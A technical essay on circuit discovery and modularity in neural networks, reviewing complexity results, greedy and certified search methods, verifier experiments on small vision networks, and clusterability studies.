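"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability", which introduced ACDC, does not prove that the circuits ACDC returns are correct or small. Most of its evidence is a comparison with circuits that people had already found, and by the paper's own account those circuits probably contain extra edges and lack some important ones. In one case, the order in which ACDC tried the edges affected the result. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, ACDC missed the negative name mover heads when it used the logit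 difference as its measure. These heads lower the score of the correct name, so removing them looks like an improvement. With the KL divergence, ACDC found them only at very small thresholds.

Two of the test networks were tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known in advance. ACDC did poorly on both when it patched in activations from corrupted inputs, but it recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero when it patched in zeros instead.

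### A circuit with one known breaking point

Adolfi and colleagues looked for a weaker requirement that a fast method can always meet, and settled on the quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the network's output and contains at least one known unit whose removal changes that output. It may also contain any number of units that do nothing.

To find a breaking point, we put the units in some order and imagine removing them one at a time until none are left. The full network passes the faithfulness test, and the empty one fails, since otherwise there would be no behaviour to explain. So somewhere in the sequence, a circuit that passes must come directly before one that fails, and the unit removed between them is a breaking point.

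A program can find a breaking point without testing every circuit in the sequence. It starts with the circuit halfway along. If that circuit passes, there must be a breaking point in the second half, and if it fails, in the first half. The program then repeats this on that half. Each test halves the range, so 1,000 units take about ten tests and 32,000 edges take about fifteen.

A toy network from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, makes the search easy to follow. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six units:

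- v₁ outputs x₂;
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁;
- v₄ and v₅ both output 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and 0 otherwise;
- v₆ always outputs 0.

The network combines the six units with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The matching pairs cancel, so the network outputs x₂. We remove a unit by setting it to zero. A circuit is faithful if it outputs x₂ for all four combinations of inputs. Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 are faithful.

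If we remove units in the order v₁ to v₆, the search first tests {v₄, v₅, v₆}, which always outputs 0, and then the network without v₁, which also always outputs 0. It therefore returns the entire network, with v₁ as the breaking point. In the opposite order, the search tests {v₁, v₂, v₃}, which passes, and then {v₁, v₂}, which fails. It returns {v₁, v₂, v₃} with v₃ as the breaking point, and never tests {v₁}, which is faithful by itself. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using gradients or other heuristics to choose an order that makes small circuits more likely. They also give a similar fast method for patching, which finds a set of units that transfers the output from another input, along with one unit that the set needs.

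They also argue that ACDC is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such circuits may fail on new inputs and may contain many unnecessary parts, which they say explains ACDC's mixed record.

This argument explains the failures better than the successes. The whole of GPT-2 small is a quasi-minimal circuit for any behaviour that has at least one indispensable unit. Quasi-minimality alone therefore gives no reason to expect a search to return a circuit as small as 68 edges out of 32,000.

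### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues arrange the possible guarantees in four grades, each stricter than the one before. Every grade requires the circuit to be faithful.

| Grade | Further requirement | Example in the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular unit breaks the circuit | {v₁, v₆} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit breaks the circuit | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
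| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of units breaks the circuit | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer units | {v₁} |

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal because v₂ and v₃ cancel each other out, so removing only one of them changes the output. It isn't subset-minimal, because removing both leaves the output unchanged. The circuit {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal but not cardinally minimal, because it is twice as large as {v₁}. Adolfi and colleagues call subset-minimal circuits "minimal" and cardinally minimal ones "minimum".

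The quasi-minimal example in the table differs from the one that Hadad and colleagues give, {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}. Removing any one of those five units changes the output, so their circuit is also locally minimal, although they describe v₁ as its only essential unit. A circuit in this network that is only quasi-minimal has to include the useless unit v₆.

They then analyse a greedy search that resembles ACDC but uses a fixed test. It removes a unit only if the remaining circuit still passes, so the final circuit always passes. One pass over n units takes n tests. When the search first keeps a unit, its current circuit is quasi-minimal. Later removals may make that unit dispensable, so a more thorough version repeats the pass until no single unit can be removed. This version always finds a locally minimal circuit in at most about n²/2 tests. For 1,000 units, it takes up to 500,000 tests, compared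 with 1,000 for a single pass and ten for the binary search.

More tests don't always give a smaller circuit. In the toy network, greedy search can remove only v₆, whatever order it uses, and further passes remove nothing else. It returns the other five units, whereas the binary search found a circuit of three when the order was favourable.

The excess can be much larger. Hadad and colleagues construct networks that output their input x, which lies between 0 and 1. One hidden unit passes x on, and the rest form pairs that carry x with opposite signs and cancel out. Removing one member of a pair changes the output, but removing the whole pair does not. With 500 pairs, greedy search keeps all 1,001 hidden units, although one is enough.

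### When adding units never hurts

In all these examples, greedy search gets stuck because a small circuit works but a larger circuit containing it does not. In the toy network, {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} isn't. A test is monotonic if adding units to a circuit that passes never makes it fail.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a single greedy pass finds a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic. Suppose the final circuit C contained a smaller circuit D that also passes. Then some unit is in C but not in D. When the search tried removing that unit, its current circuit included all of C, so the circuit left after the removal still included all of D. By monotonicity, that circuit would have passed, and the search would have removed the unit. But the unit is in C, so no such D exists.

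A subset-minimal circuit may still be much larger than the smallest one. The party host from the earlier example has to leave people out until no two guests have quarrelled. This test is monotonic, since leaving out more people never causes a quarrel. If Ann has quarrelled with ten people who all get on with each other, leaving out Ann is enough. But if the host starts with an empty guest list and considers Ann first, the host invites her and then has to leave out the other ten. That set of ten is subset-minimal, because none of them can be invited while Ann is on the list.

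Real networks may well violate monotonicity. If we require a circuit for IOI to reach a certain logit difference, adding the negative name movers to a circuit that barely meets this requirement could make it fail.

### Tests that cover a whole region

Hadad and colleagues looked for tests that are monotonic by construction. They combine two requirements, each of which covers infinitely many cases.

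For input robustness, the researcher chooses some images and a radius ε. The circuit's outputs must stay within a tolerance δ of the network's on every image that differs from a chosen one by at most ε in each pixel. This guarantee falls between a local and a global one.

For patching robustness, the input image stays fixed while the activations of units outside the circuit vary. The circuit must match the full network for any activations that the network produces in those units on images in a chosen region.

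A program can't check infinitely many images one by one, so Hadad and colleagues use a neural network verifier, which is software that tries to prove that no input in a region leads to a forbidden output. It calculates bounds on what each layer can produce and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. To test input robustness, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, give both the same image, and check whether the outputs can differ by more than δ. To test patching robustness, they give the full network a different image and copy the resulting activations into the units outside the circuit. Exact verification is NP-hard for networks of this kind, so even one step of the greedy search can take a long time.

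The combined test is monotonic if the region that supplies the patches contains the region of inputs and the activations over the patching region are "closed under concatenation". Closure means that if some units show one pattern of activations on one image in the patching region, and other units show another pattern on a second image, then some image in that region produces both patterns together. A unit added to the circuit computes its own activation instead of receiving a patch. Under these conditions, the test of the smaller circuit already covered the resulting combination of activations, so if the smaller circuit passed, the larger one passes too.

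The closure condition is very restrictive. In a plain layered network, the first layer's activations determine the second layer's. Closure requires that every first-layer pattern can occur with every second-layer pattern, which is possible only if the second layer's activations are constant over the region. The condition could hold for units within a single layer that depend on different pixels, but not for a whole layered network whose output varies. Hadad and colleagues made the patching region larger than the input region in their experiments, but they do not describe checking for closure. Since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, a test may still be monotonic when they fail, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

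### Finding the smallest circuit through blocking sets

If the test is monotonic, another method can find the smallest circuit. It uses blocking sets, which are sets of units that overlap every faithful circuit. Adolfi and colleagues call these necessary circuits. To check whether a set is blocking, we only need to remove it from the full network and test what remains. If the remaining network fails, monotonicity means that every circuit inside it fails too, so every faithful circuit must include at least one of the removed units.

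A circuit is faithful if and only if it contains at least one unit from, or "hits", every blocking set. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest set of units that hits every blocking set. For example, suppose a network has units a, b, c and d, and a circuit is faithful if it contains a and at least one of b and c. Removing a alone makes the network fail, and so does removing b and c together, so {a} and {b, c} are blocking sets. The smallest sets that hit both are {a, b} and {a, c}, and these are the smallest faithful circuits.

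The algorithm tests removing each unit alone, then every pair, then every set of three, skipping any set that contains a blocking set already found. After each round, a solver finds the smallest set that contains at least one unit from every blocking set found so far. If this hitting set passes the faithfulness test, it is the smallest circuit. If it fails, its size is still a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, because any faithful circuit must contain a unit from each of these blocking sets, and perhaps from others.

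Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, and a network may have a very large number of blocking sets. The method is useful when small blocking sets are enough to determine the answer and the solver can solve the resulting hitting-set problem, as modern solvers often can.

### What certification found in small vision networks

Hadad and colleagues tried these methods on four image networks. The MNIST network recognises handwritten digits, the CIFAR-10 network sorts small photographs into ten classes, and the GTSRB network recognises German traffic signs. The TaxiNet network estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of a runway. In the MNIST network, the units were 34 individual neurons, in layers of 13, 11 and 10, though one of the paper's tables gives the total as 31. In the other networks, the units were convolutional filters, each of which detects one small pattern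 anywhere in the image. The search did not treat the later, fully connected layers of those networks as units, so those layers stayed in every circuit.

The main experiment ran the greedy search on at least 100 batches of three images per network, which gave one circuit per batch. All units outside the circuit had zero activation. One version of the search tested each removal on the three images alone, and the other used the verifier to certify the regions around them. The verifier was then used to check how many circuits from each version were robust.

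| Network | Units | Size, tested on images | Robust | Time | Size, certified | Robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

The 100% follows from the method, since the certified search never removes a unit without a proof. The failure rate of the ordinary circuits is more informative. On TaxiNet, more than nine in ten stopped matching the network under some change of at most 0.005 per pixel to the images used to find them. Preventing this took only about one extra filter on average. On MNIST, the certified circuits were mostly the ordinary circuits plus about four neurons, with fewer than one neuron missing on average.

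Certified circuits grow quickly as the region gets larger. For MNIST, they averaged 15.8 neurons at a radius of 0.01 and 28.8, most of the network, at 0.05. For TaxiNet, when the radius doubled from 0.005 to 0.01, the guarantee was still sound, but the circuits kept an average of 7.9 of the eight filters.

The choice of test mattered even more than certification. The main test for MNIST required the correct digit's logit to stay within 2 of its original value. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct digit to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, the ordinary search's circuits averaged 5.2 neurons, and 73% were robust. When they required all ten logits to stay within 4 of their original values, the circuits averaged 25.6 neurons, and only 6% were robust.

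Hadad and colleagues also tested robustness to patching. They compared circuits that the verifier had certified over a whole region of patches with circuits from searches that used either zero patching or mean patching, which sets each unit outside the circuit to its average over 100 training images.

| Network | Zero: size | Zero: robust | Mean: size | Mean: robust | Certified: size | Certified: time |
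|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

Neither fixed baseline was consistently better. The CIFAR-10 percentages leave out the 31% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time. With zero patching, the reported rate of robust circuits is 46.4%, but including those cases would put it anywhere from 32%, if none of them were robust, to 63%, if all were. The CIFAR-10 circuits contain about 90% of the filters, because the tolerance in this experiment was only 0.1, compared with 2.0 in the experiment on input robustness.

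Patching robustness is a weaker requirement than it may appear, because the patches come from images almost identical to the original. Units outside the circuit therefore still carry nearly all their usual information, unlike ablated units. This probably explains why the certified circuits for MNIST averaged only 11.3 neurons at a radius of 0.005, compared with about 20 for zero patching. At a radius of 0.05, the certified circuits averaged 23.2 neurons, while zero patching still gave about 20 because its search does not use the radius.

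Hadad and colleagues also applied the combined test to 50 single images from MNIST, using blocking sets of up to three neurons. With 34 neurons, there are 6,579 such sets for each image. No circuit was smaller than the corresponding hitting set, and some circuits from the greedy search were the same size. Some of the hitting sets also passed the test. We would expect these results if the test was monotonic, but they don't prove that it was. Without monotonicity, both the lower bound and the claim to have found a smallest circuit are uncertain. The binary search was the fastest but returned larger circuits.

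In one run, every neuron was removable, and Hadad and colleagues excluded the resulting empty circuit from their results. Patching every neuron produces the network's output on a slightly different image. For that digit, the output evidently never moved by more than the tolerance.

### Beyond small networks

Certifying a CIFAR-10 circuit took roughly 41 seconds per filter, about 13,000 times as long as finding one with the ordinary test. At that rate, a single pass over the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small would take 15 days, and there is no reason to think each query would be as quick on a much larger network. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to scale as verifiers improve. They say verifiers now routinely handle moderately large image networks but still struggle with transformers. So far, the method's guarantees cover networks with 8 to 72 searchable units.

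*Certified Circuits* (2026) avoids the verifier by certifying a different property, that the decision to include or exclude a unit would stay the same after a limited number of edits to the examples in the dataset. It uses randomized smoothing, a technique first developed for classifiers. A smoothed classifier returns the most common answer across many randomly altered copies of an input. If the majority is large enough, we can prove that no sufficiently small change to the input would overturn it. *Certified Circuits* applies this idea to the dataset instead of a single input. It treats the search algorithm as a black box that takes a dataset and returns a decision about each unit, so it works with searches over neurons or over edges.

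This approach requires repeated runs of the search but no proof about the network's activations, so the network's size affects only how much compute those runs take. But a stable decision can still be wrong. If a search leaves out the negative name movers on almost every version of a dataset, smoothing will confirm that decision even if they belong in the circuit.

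## Do worst-case proofs say anything about trained networks?

Worst-case proofs alone imply very little about trained networks. The proofs use untrained networks translated from graph problems, and training might produce networks in which the smallest circuit is easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence suggests it is hard to find in trained networks too, but most of that evidence shows only that current search methods make mistakes, which could also happen on an easy problem.

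### Hard problems with easy cases

Satisfiability (SAT) problems can be much harder in the worst case than in typical cases, and their difficulty depends much more on the formula's structure than on its size. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, with formulas that may contain millions of variables. Yet the same solvers can fail on a 240-variable formula stating that 16 pigeons can sit in 15 holes without sharing, with one variable for each pairing of a pigeon and a hole. The claim is obviously false, but the number of steps the standard technique needs to refute it grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

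Hard cases aren't always contrived, though. Imagine a large group of people in which a coin flip decides whether each pair know each other. A simple greedy search usually finds a clique about half as large as the largest one. Nobody knows a fast method that does much better, though theorists have been looking for one since the 1970s.

To prove something similar about circuits, a theorist would have to specify which networks are typical. Coin flips do this for graphs, but which trained networks are typical depends on the architecture, the data and the training procedure, and we have no good mathematical description of the networks that come out. Adolfi and colleagues chose worst-case analysis partly for this reason. They argue that so little is known about the networks researchers study that it makes sense to ask first what can be solved without extra assumptions. Neither their theorems nor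 those of Hadad and colleagues cover an average case.

### What solvers can take over

When the inputs are given, a SAT solver could search for a small sufficient circuit, or for a few neurons to ablate, clamp or patch. It could also establish robustness by showing that no combination of neurons is damaging. Nobody has shown how to translate the search for necessary circuits into a SAT problem, and the search for circuits that match the network on every input is probably too hard for a SAT solver.

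A translation that is fast in theory can still produce an enormous formula. The activations change with the choice of circuit, so the formula has to describe the network's arithmetic bit by bit. GPT-2 small has around 85 million weights outside its embeddings. With 16-bit numbers, the formula would have to describe over a billion one-bit additions for every token in the prompt, not counting multiplications.

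Neural network verifiers give more direct evidence, because they also solve an NP-hard problem and Hadad and colleagues ran one on trained networks. The verifier had a limit of 45 seconds to split the problem into cases and decide whether a circuit from the ordinary search was robust to small changes in the image. It timed out on only 1% of circuits for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1.6% for GTSRB and 5% for TaxiNet. When they tested robustness to patching instead, it timed out on 12% of circuits for MNIST and on 31% for CIFAR-10, even with a limit of 120 seconds for CIFAR-10.

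The low rates in the first test make the verifier look slightly better than it is. Most of those circuits were not robust, and a single bad image is enough to prove that. Proving that no bad image exists tends to take longer, and the certified search has to do so before every removal. On MNIST, the search took about 18 seconds per neuron at a radius of 0.01 and 50 seconds at a radius of 0.05, which is more than the 45 seconds allowed for splitting cases. The verifier therefore probably ran out of time on many removals at the larger radius. Because the search keeps any neuron that it cannot prove removable, some neurons in the large circuits at that radius may be there only because of the time limit. This network has 10,479 parameters, about a ten-thousandth as many as GPT-2 small.

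### Does the experimental record fit the proofs?

Adolfi and colleagues write that experimental results suggest worst-case analysis "captures a lower bound on real-world complexity". Normally the worst case is an upper bound, because for any given method, no network takes longer than the worst network of the same size. Perhaps they mean that real interpretability work includes tasks the formal problem leaves out, such as working out what the circuit computes. That is plausible, but it doesn't tell us whether the formal problem is hard on the networks people study.

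Their evidence is that methods like ACDC often return unfaithful or oversized circuits, and that performance varies greatly between tasks and settings. They argue we should expect this from polynomial-time methods on an NP-hard problem, since complexity theorists have shown limits to how well fast heuristics can do on such problems.

A crude method can fail even on an easy problem. A driver who always takes the street that points most directly at the destination will often miss the fastest route, which a navigation program finds almost instantly. Superfluous edges in ACDC's circuits could therefore mean either that small circuits are hard to find or that ACDC is a poor method. The limits on how many mistakes a heuristic makes don't settle which is true, because they concern all networks of a given size, and trained networks are a tiny fraction of those.

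Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could in principle have a "benevolent" structure on which general-purpose heuristics work well, but they say the available evidence is against this. A better test would be to train networks of increasing size on the same task, run an exact method on each, and see whether the running time grows exponentially. Another would be to compare the sizes of the circuits that fast methods return with a proven lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit.

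### Would sparse or redundant networks be easier to search?

The main reason for optimism is the circuit hypothesis, the idea that a small part of a network produces each of its abilities. But the reduction from CLIQUE shows that the search can be hard even when the circuit is small and the wiring is sparse. In the network built from a group of 1,000 people, 998 of each edge neuron's 1,000 incoming connections have a weight of zero. Barez and colleagues list training for sparse weights as one way to make a network interpretable by design. Such training may well produce smaller circuits, but sparsity alone does not guarantee that a fast method can find the smallest one.

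Adolfi and colleagues mention redundancy as an example of structure that could make the search for circuits easier. If many circuits produce the same behaviour, a search is more likely to find one of them. But each additional circuit is also a rival explanation of the behaviour, so the researcher has less reason to believe the one the search found.

Say a behaviour needs five neurons out of 1,000, and 50 of the 1,000 can contribute to it. If the 50 form ten separate groups of five, there are ten working circuits, and a random set of five neurons has about a one in 800 billion chance of being one of them. If instead there are five roles with ten interchangeable neurons each, there are 100,000 working circuits, and the chance improves to about one in 80 million. For blind sampling, the chance of success is the number of working circuits divided by the number of possible ones, so it rises in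 exact proportion to the number that work.

But nobody searches blindly. Adding neurons never hurts in this example, so greedy search finds a working set of five neurons using 1,000 tests, even without redundancy. Methods that ablate each neuron alone and score the effect do worse with redundancy, because every neuron has a backup and so every score is zero. Something similar happened in the IOI circuit, where backup heads masked the effect of removing the name movers.

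Redundant groups can also differ in size. Suppose that either a group of five neurons or a separate group of 50 can produce the behaviour, and greedy search considers the neurons in random order. It removes the first neuron it reaches, because the other group still works, and then has to keep that other group. The first neuron is in the larger group ten times out of eleven, so the search usually ends up with the smaller one. This kind of redundancy is therefore fairly harmless. Cancellation is much worse, because it can leave greedy search with a huge number of unnecessary units. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small show that trained networks can contain parts that work against each other, but it is unknown how often such parts cause a search to keep unnecessary units.

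### Structure that someone has to find first

A program can exploit a problem's helpful structure only if someone supplies or finds that structure. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example about a system's inputs rather than its internal units. The task is to decide which inputs we can drop without changing any of the system's decisions. If we have only a compact description of how to compute the decisions, checking whether we can drop even one input is coNP-complete.

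Simas then examines a classifier of handwritten digits that reads 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to preserve every prediction on 510 held-out images, but 15 are necessary to do so on all 4.3 billion possible combinations of values. The larger check is feasible because the classifier is a decision tree. Its leaves divide the possible inputs into boxes, and every input in a box gets the same prediction, so a program can compare boxes instead of going through the inputs one by one. A set of blocks is insufficient if two boxes with different predictions overlap on every block in the set.

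A neural network doesn't come with a manageable list of boxes. It may have some other structure that would make circuit search just as easy, but Simas points out that finding and validating it is additional work. For a trained network, that work could be the hard part.

### Networks with a known circuit

Researchers can measure a search method's errors more precisely when they know the right answer. ACDC, with zeros as the baseline, recovered the known circuits in two small networks produced by Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. This is encouraging, but a compiled network is as artificial as one built from CLIQUE, because it was designed to have a clean circuit. Success on it is no better evidence about typical networks than failure on a contrived one.

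The networks in InterpBench (2024) are intended to be more realistic. Each was trained so that chosen parts act as the variables in a known algorithm, with a penalty for any influence from the other parts. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, but the training still forces the network to have one circuit and suppresses the backups that complicated the search in GPT-2 small. The known circuit may also not be the smallest, because the training doesn't rule out a shortcut through fewer units.

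*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) presents statistical tests for ordinary trained models, where nobody knows the right circuit. The tests check whether a circuit performs as well as the full model, whether the behaviour disappears without it, and whether it contains unnecessary edges. Of the six published circuits tested, those built into compiled networks had the expected properties, while those that researchers had found in trained models had them to varying degrees.

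Adolfi and colleagues cite these results as support for their view. The results show that published circuits often fall short of the ideal, but not whether this is because the problem is hard or because the methods are weak. A circuit could also pass every test and still be far from the smallest, because testing edges one at a time can establish only local minimality.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, compares search methods on the same tasks and language models. In its circuit track, each method produces circuits of many sizes, from a tiny fraction of the edges up to the whole network. A method scores well if even its small circuits are faithful. Methods that estimate each edge's effect from gradients did well, as did methods that use optimisation to learn which edges to keep. The benchmark can show that one method finds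 smaller faithful circuits than another, but even the top-scoring method's circuits might be much larger than the smallest faithful ones.

### Distance from the smallest circuit

None of these benchmarks measures how much larger a circuit in a large model is than the smallest one that would work. Hadad and colleagues came closest when they compared circuits for the MNIST network with lower bounds on circuit size from blocking sets. Even on a network this small, the blocking-set method was the slowest of the three they compared. They spread its queries over 14 parallel workers and limited each one to 30 seconds.

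One could try the same method on GPT-2 small, with ordinary tests in place of the verifier. There are 497,784 ways to remove up to three of its 144 heads, and testing them all on a set of prompts would take a lot of compute but would be possible. With 32,000 edges as the units, there would be about five trillion sets of up to three, which is too many to test.

The larger problem is that the bound might be invalid or too low to be useful. It holds only if the test is monotonic, which the negative name movers make doubtful for IOI. Backups also weaken the bound. In the example with ten separate groups of five neurons, removing fewer than ten neurons never affects the behaviour, so tests on sets of up to three find no blocking sets and give a lower bound of zero. A program would have to remove neurons ten at a time to learn anything about the smallest circuit's size, and there are about 3 ×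 10²³ ways to choose ten neurons from 1,000. Greedy search easily finds one of the smallest circuits in that network, but proving that no circuit is smaller is hard.

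## Can a whole network be divided into modules?

A program can divide any network into blocks, so the test of modularity is how well the best divisions separate the network. Trained image networks usually divide a little more cleanly than shuffled copies, but in the standard experiments most of the connection weight still runs between blocks. Which neurons are grouped together also depends on how the researcher measures interaction.

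### Nearly decomposable systems

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its parts are weak but not negligible, and generally weaker than the interactions inside each part. In a company, for example, people in one department may talk all day and send the other departments a weekly report. Simon argued that each part of such a system behaves almost independently over short periods. If neural networks were like this, a researcher could study one module at a time and then combine the results.

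### How to score a division

We treat the network as a graph, with a vertex for each neuron and an edge for each connection. An edge's weight is usually the absolute value of the connection's weight. A vertex's degree is the total weight of its edges.

To compute the normalised cut, we divide the weight of the edges leaving each block by the sum of the degrees in that block, then add up the results. Lower values are better. Dividing the total by the number of blocks gives the average share of a block's edge weight that crosses its boundary.

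Newman's modularity score compares a division with chance. For a graph with m edges of equal weight, it is

Q = Σ [e/m − (d/2m)²],

where the sum runs over the blocks, e is the number of edges inside a block, and d is the sum of its degrees. The squared term is the share of edges we would expect inside the block if we rewired the graph at random and kept every vertex's degree. High values are better.

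Suppose nodes A, B and C form a triangle, D, E and F form another, and one edge joins C to D. The graph has seven edges, and the degrees of the nodes in each triangle add up to seven.

| Division | Normalised cut | Modularity |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C}, {D, E, F} | 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29 | 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 0.36 |
| {A, B}, {C, D, E, F} | 2/4 + 2/10 = 0.70 | 0.12 |
| One block | 0 | 0 |
| Six single vertices | 6 | −0.17 |

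Of these two-way splits, the one into triangles is best on both scores. But the normalised cut is lowest when we don't divide the graph at all, so the researcher has to choose the number of blocks, whereas maximising modularity also determines that number.

Information-based measures use the activity of the units instead of their connections. We split the units into two groups and measure the mutual information between them, which is how much knowing the activity of one group reduces our uncertainty about the activity of the other. This is also the information we lose if we describe the groups as independent, so the best split is the one with the least mutual information. Much of the work on this problem comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness.

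### How hard is it to find the best division?

A network of 100 units can be split in two in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. Brandes, Delling and colleagues proved in *Maximizing Modularity is hard* that finding the division with the highest modularity is NP-hard. Their reduction starts from the problem of dividing a list of numbers into groups of three with equal totals.

For the numbers 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, which add up to 14, they build two cliques of 14 vertices each and add one vertex per number. Each number's vertex connects to that many members of each clique (three for a 3), and every clique member gets exactly one such connection. The proof assumes at least three cliques, but two are enough to show how it works. In the best division, each clique has its own block and each number's vertex joins one of them. However we assign the numbers, 14 edges cross between the blocks, so only the squared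 terms vary. Their sum is smallest when the blocks' degrees are equal, which happens when the numbers in each block have the same total. Totals of 7 and 7 give a modularity of 0.43333, and totals of 6 and 8 give 0.43329. To know whether the higher score is possible, we have to solve the number puzzle.

The two scores are so close that this proof doesn't rule out good approximations. *Network Clustering via Maximizing Modularity* (2016) shows that even deciding whether a graph has a division that scores above zero is NP-hard, which rules out a guarantee within any constant factor. For sufficient circuits, the corresponding question is still open. The 2016 result may matter less for graphs with obvious modules, since the difficulty is in telling a graph with no modular division from one with some. According to *The parameterised complexity of computing the maximum modularity of a graph* (2018),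 a constant-factor method exists for certain families of graphs, but maximising modularity remains NP-hard even if we allow only two blocks.

Minimising the normalised cut is also NP-hard. A standard algorithm can quickly find the split that cuts the least weight, but that split often just separates one weakly connected neuron from the rest. The normalised cut discourages such unbalanced splits by dividing the cut weight by each block's total degree, which makes the problem hard.

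A fast, exact method exists for mutual information. *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* (2017) shows that mutual information between the two groups is submodular, a form of diminishing returns: adding a unit to a large group raises the measure by no more than adding the same unit to a smaller group inside it. The measure is also symmetric, meaning that swapping the two groups doesn't change its value. For functions with both properties, Queyranne's algorithm finds the best split of N units with about N³ evaluations, or roughly a million for 100 units. Some later measures from integrated information theory are not submodular, so the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find their best split, although it worked almost perfectly for two of them in the tests in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*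 (2017).

This doesn't solve the problem for neural networks. Each evaluation requires estimating the mutual information between large groups of neurons. Like the plain cut, the measure also doesn't require the parts to be balanced. A neuron that never activates shares no information with the rest, so separating it loses nothing, and this useless split can count as the best one.

### What spectral and greedy methods return

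Spectral clustering replaces the normalised cut with an easier problem. Each vertex can take any number, rather than one of the two labels used in an exact two-way split. The method finds numbers that differ as little as possible across heavy edges without all being the same. An eigenvector of a matrix built from the graph gives these numbers, and a computer can calculate it quickly. For the two triangles, the numbers are 1 for A and B, 0.59 for C, −0.59 for D, and −1 for E and F. Splitting the vertices by sign recovers the triangles.

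For k blocks, the method uses k eigenvectors to place each neuron at a point in k-dimensional space, then groups nearby points. The resulting division may not be the best one, but the corresponding eigenvalues add up to a lower bound on the normalised cut of every division into k blocks, so we can tell how far the division could be from the best. For the triangles, the bound is 0.20 and the division's normalised cut is 0.29.

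Greedy merging is a common method for finding a partition with high modularity. It starts with every vertex in its own block, repeatedly merges the two blocks whose union raises the score most, and stops when no merger helps. On the triangles, it joins A to B and E to F, then adds C to the first pair and D to the second, and stops. In general, it guarantees only that merging any two of the final blocks would not raise the score, and it can't undo an early mistake because it never splits a block.

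### Small modules can disappear

Even a perfect search for the highest modularity can miss obvious modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy found in *Resolution limit in community detection* that such a search may merge modules below a certain size, which depends on the number of edges in the whole network.

This is because, under the formula for Q, merging two blocks joined by a single edge raises the score whenever the product of their degree sums is less than 2m. The two triangles stay separate because 7 × 7 is more than 14. If N triangles are arranged in a ring, with one edge between each pair of neighbours, each triangle has a degree sum of 8 and the ring has 4N edges, so 2m = 8N. With nine or more triangles, 8 × 8 is less than 8N, so merging neighbours raises the score even though the triangles themselves have not changed.

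*Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015) puts the threshold at √(m/2) internal edges, which is 100 for a graph with 20,000 edges. *Estimating the resolution limit of the map equation in community detection* (2014) states that any global score for a single-level division must either have a resolution limit or leave the scale to the researcher. With the normalised cut, the researcher sets the scale by choosing the number of blocks.

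### Are trained networks more clusterable than chance?

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) used spectral clustering to divide image networks into 12 blocks. It compared each network with 50 copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer, which keeps the same weights but removes their learned arrangement. Many of the networks had been pruned by gradually setting 90% of their weights to zero during training.

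The perceptrons had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The larger convolutional network was a VGG, a standard design for image recognition. An L1 penalty pushes weights towards zero during training. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Network | Cut, trained | Cut, shuffled | Runs that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
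| Same, pruned, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned, with L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned, with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The perceptrons trained without an L1 or L2 penalty were reliably more clusterable than their shuffled copies. The convolutional results were mixed. Six large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, were more clusterable than nearly all of 100 shuffled copies, but sometimes only slightly. ResNet-50 had a cut of 4.13, while its shuffled copies averaged 4.19.

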